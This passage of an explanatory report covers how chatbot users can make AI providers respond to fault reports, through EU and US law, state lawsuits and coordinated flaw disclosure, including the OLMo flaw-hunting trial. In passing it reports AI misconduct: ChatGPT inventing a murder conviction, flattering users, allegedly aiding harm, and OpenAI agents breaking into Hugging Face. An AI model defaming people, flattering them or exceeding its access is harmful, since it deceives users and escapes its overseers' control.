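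Users still have to trust the company that a version number is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall found no company among the nine that lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one used in its published safety tests. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict independent benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. A stronger guarantee is possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from the version's contents, so any alteration produces a new code, and it keeps the old versions available.

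Chat users could manage with less: a dated version beside each answer would let them match a change in behaviour to an update. OpenAI's note of 28 May already does part of this by mentioning bullet points. To find out whether the thumbs-down ratings contributed to the change, the user would need OpenAI to explain why it made the change.

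## Can a user oblige a provider to respond to a report?

A user who has shown that a fault persists may want the provider to acknowledge the report, correct the fault or explain what caused it. At the end of 2026, no general law in the EU or the US entitles them to any of these if the complaint is only that a chatbot flatters them or uses too many bullet points. The main exceptions are European and depend on the kind of fault:

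| What the user wants | When EU law requires it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | When the user makes a request about their own personal data, or reports illegal content that the service hosts |
| Correction | When the system produces false personal data about the user, though it is unsettled what counts as a correction |
| Explanation | After certain automated decisions that seriously affect the person, such as refusing them a loan |

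The Digital Services Act requires hosting providers to acknowledge reports about content they host. This duty applies to a published custom version of ChatGPT, but it is less clear whether it covers an answer that ChatGPT wrote in a private chat. OpenAI promises on its reporting form to acknowledge reports, but it can change that policy.

### False statements about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data about them corrected. A company normally has one month to tell a person who requests a correction what it has done or why it has refused. In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that the accuracy rule covers ChatGPT's answers about people. The task force added that the technical difficulty of preventing false answers is no excuse, according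 to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The Vienna privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under these rules. The first, in April 2024, was about ChatGPT giving a wrong date of birth for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. The complaint did not name him, but he confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and OpenAI had told him this was impossible.

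The second case was far more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime. ChatGPT did get his home town and the number of his sons right, which made the story more believable. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got what noyb (2025) calls a "template-answer". In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it gave accurate answers about him.

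Neither complaint has led to a decision. Both moved to the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office. In autumn 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed Schrems's complaint as pending after 29 months, and noyb listed Holmen's as pending after 20. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024 over other parts of the GDPR. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the case belonged to the Irish regulator, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

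Regulators can still get a better reply from a company. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all their personal data that it had used in training. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch regulator that October. The Irish commission took over the case and wrote to OpenAI in September 2024, and OpenAI sent a fuller answer three weeks later.

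OpenAI then explained that it has no index of people in its training data. It could search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but couldn't find every mention of a person. It found no instance of this person's email address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The commission treated the complaint as settled because the person did not write to it again.

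### Blocking an answer and correcting a model

OpenAI has typically offered to block answers about a person instead of correcting them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Suppose ChatGPT falsely describes a woman called Anna Berg as a convicted thief. OpenAI could respond in several ways, and only fine-tuning would change the weights of the current model:

| Remedy | What it does | What can still go wrong |
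|---|---|---|
| Block | Software stops any answer that contains Berg's name | Users can't get true information about her or anyone else with that name, and the claim may return in a product without the block |
| Web search | Adds accurate pages about her to the context | The claim may return when search is off or finds nothing |
| Filtering training data | Removes text about her before OpenAI trains a later model | The current model doesn't change, and a later one could invent a crime without having read about one |
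| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the weights to make true answers more likely | A differently worded question may still bring out the claim, and unrelated answers may change |

ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it gained web search, but noyb argued that the false information was still in the system, according to an AFP report in Dawn (2025). That may be true, though the story probably isn't stored as a sentence that OpenAI could delete. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that the right to correction assumes somebody can locate the error, which is seldom possible when a model generates text probabilistically.

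*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) argues that filters and blocks are inadequate, especially as models improve and people become more likely to believe and repeat what they read. However, *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025) explains that the GDPR doesn't require complete accuracy in all circumstances. Whether a filter can satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule is still an open legal question.

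A reliable block would prevent most of the harm to a private person like Holmen, and few people need to ask ChatGPT about him. It would suit Schrems much less, because people have good reasons to look up a public figure and a block would remove the correct facts along with the wrong birthday.

Correcting a published source doesn't reliably correct a model either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models, without documents to consult, on 59 questions about texts whose serious errors had been officially corrected. The models gave neither the error nor the correction in 57% of their answers. In the rest, they repeated the error 45% of the time. All five wrongly answered that a test for certain plastics that touch food was optional, as the EU regulation had stated before it was corrected.

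### What the AI Act adds

Most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control. According to Reed Smith, these rules take effect on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

| Right or duty | Status at the end of 2026 | Ordinary chatbots |
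|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI | Applies | Covered |
| Complaining to an authority | Applies | Covered, if the company may have broken the Act |
| Monitoring a system after release | Tied to the postponed high-risk rules | Left out |
| Getting an explanation of a decision | Tied to the postponed high-risk rules | Left out |

Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. A chatbot posing as a human would be grounds for a complaint, but a wrong answer about a recipe would not, because the Act doesn't require an ordinary chatbot to be right. The authority can use the complaint in its enforcement work, but the provider doesn't have to answer the person who made it. Some users may not have an authority to write to, since only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated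 theirs in June 2026, according to Forkast.

The right to an explanation applies to organisations that use high-risk systems to make important decisions about people. A rejected job applicant could use it to ask the employer what part the AI had played, but it doesn't cover a ChatGPT user who wants OpenAI to explain why the chatbot's tone changed. Because the right depends on the high-risk rules, people probably can't use it before December 2027. The GDPR already gives people a narrower right to information about automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

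Post-market monitoring requires a provider to keep collecting evidence about how its system performs after release. Steptoe notes that providers of high-risk systems will still need a monitoring plan, and that the European Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Monitoring could make user reports more useful to a company, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to a reply. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including some behind ordinary chatbots, already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the threshold is high and covers harms such as a death or serious damage to someone's health.

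### Reporting an incident to a US state

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" and lets members of the public report them too. Both use a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services. The form must have fields for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

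Few chatbot faults would qualify, because the law covers catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. ChatGPT's false claims to Allan Brooks would have fallen far short of either threshold. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics also object that the law omits disinformation and discrimination.

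Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from public-records law, and the public will get only an anonymised yearly summary, the first due on 1 January 2027.

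New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It is unclear whether New York will accept reports from the public. Neither state's law obliges a company to answer a user.

### Lawsuits by states

A user who has suffered harm can sue, but one person may be unable to afford a lawsuit or prove that the chatbot was responsible. A state attorney general can combine many people's experiences in one case and ask a court to order changes to the product.

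Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). The state brought ten counts and is seeking damages, an injunction and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land.

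Eight more states sued on 14 October with similar allegations, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users. California's suit of 16 November is less relevant to chatbot users because it concerns how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

In these suits, an unanswered report could help show that a company knew about a danger, so a user has good reason to keep a dated copy. Florida's attorney general, for example, accused OpenAI of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to Fortune (2026). A suit for deceptive marketing can also hold a company to its public promises about safety, including those that no other law required.

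Still, users can't make an attorney general sue, and a case can take years. States are likely to prioritize cases involving deaths or harm to children over those about annoying faults. But the threat of a suit can lead companies to change their practices before any judgment. After Kentucky sued the companion service Character.AI, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some chatbot companies had begun doing so to prepare for investigations.

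### Borrowing from software security

Software companies have a more reliable way of handling reports from outsiders, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a security hole tells the company privately and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing it. The company has a strong reason to reply, because the details will probably come out whether or not it has fixed the hole. In some sectors the law also requires a process for handling these reports, as it does for US federal agencies and their IT contractors.

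*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. Reporters would use a standard form, and companies would accept reports about many kinds of fault, not just security holes. Companies would also promise not to take legal action against people who test their systems in good faith, since a company's terms may forbid the tests needed to demonstrate a fault. A shared centre would pass each report to every company whose models might have the same problem. As in software security, companies that joined would commit to replying.

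The main objection is that faulty behaviour is harder to define and fix than a security hole. An engineer can usually reproduce a security hole, patch it and check that the same attack now fails. A model might give a bad answer 2% of the time, so one bad answer doesn't show whether anything is wrong beyond its known error rate. Retraining the model to fix one behaviour can also change others.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that ran into these difficulties. At a hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and submitted 200 reports. The reviewers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. They returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the report gave an example of a known type of failure without showing a systematic problem.

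The reviewers then offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for evidence of a wider pattern. One security engineer, frustrated at first by the rejections, learned to collect that evidence and earned $2,350. Outsiders can therefore produce useful reports about behaviour, but these participants had coaching from reviewers in the room, which an ordinary user who clicks a thumbs-down button doesn't get.

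McGregor and colleagues also found that nobody can show that a model has violated its intended behaviour unless the developer has stated what that behaviour is. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution already state much of what their developers intend. A user who found that ChatGPT gave false praise in 30 of 100 test chats could cite the Spec's rule on truthfulness. That report would be much stronger than one based on a single flattering reply.

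Companies have adopted only parts of the proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept reports of security vulnerabilities and sometimes pay for them, but they often exclude reports of harmful or incorrect content or send them through other channels. Many smaller companies do less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 AI vendors, though the researchers may have missed some. Another seven vendors refused reports about AI faults.

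Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since built a shared reporting tool, described in *FLARE-AI*. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms asked for the model's name but not for its version or how the person had used it (through the website, the API or another company's product). Engineers need both details to find a fault.

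Their own form has six required questions and can send one report to several companies and incident databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop it, and several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to it. But the tool was still a demonstration when the paper came out, and participation is voluntary. The researchers have not yet measured whether companies act on its reports faster than on those they receive now.
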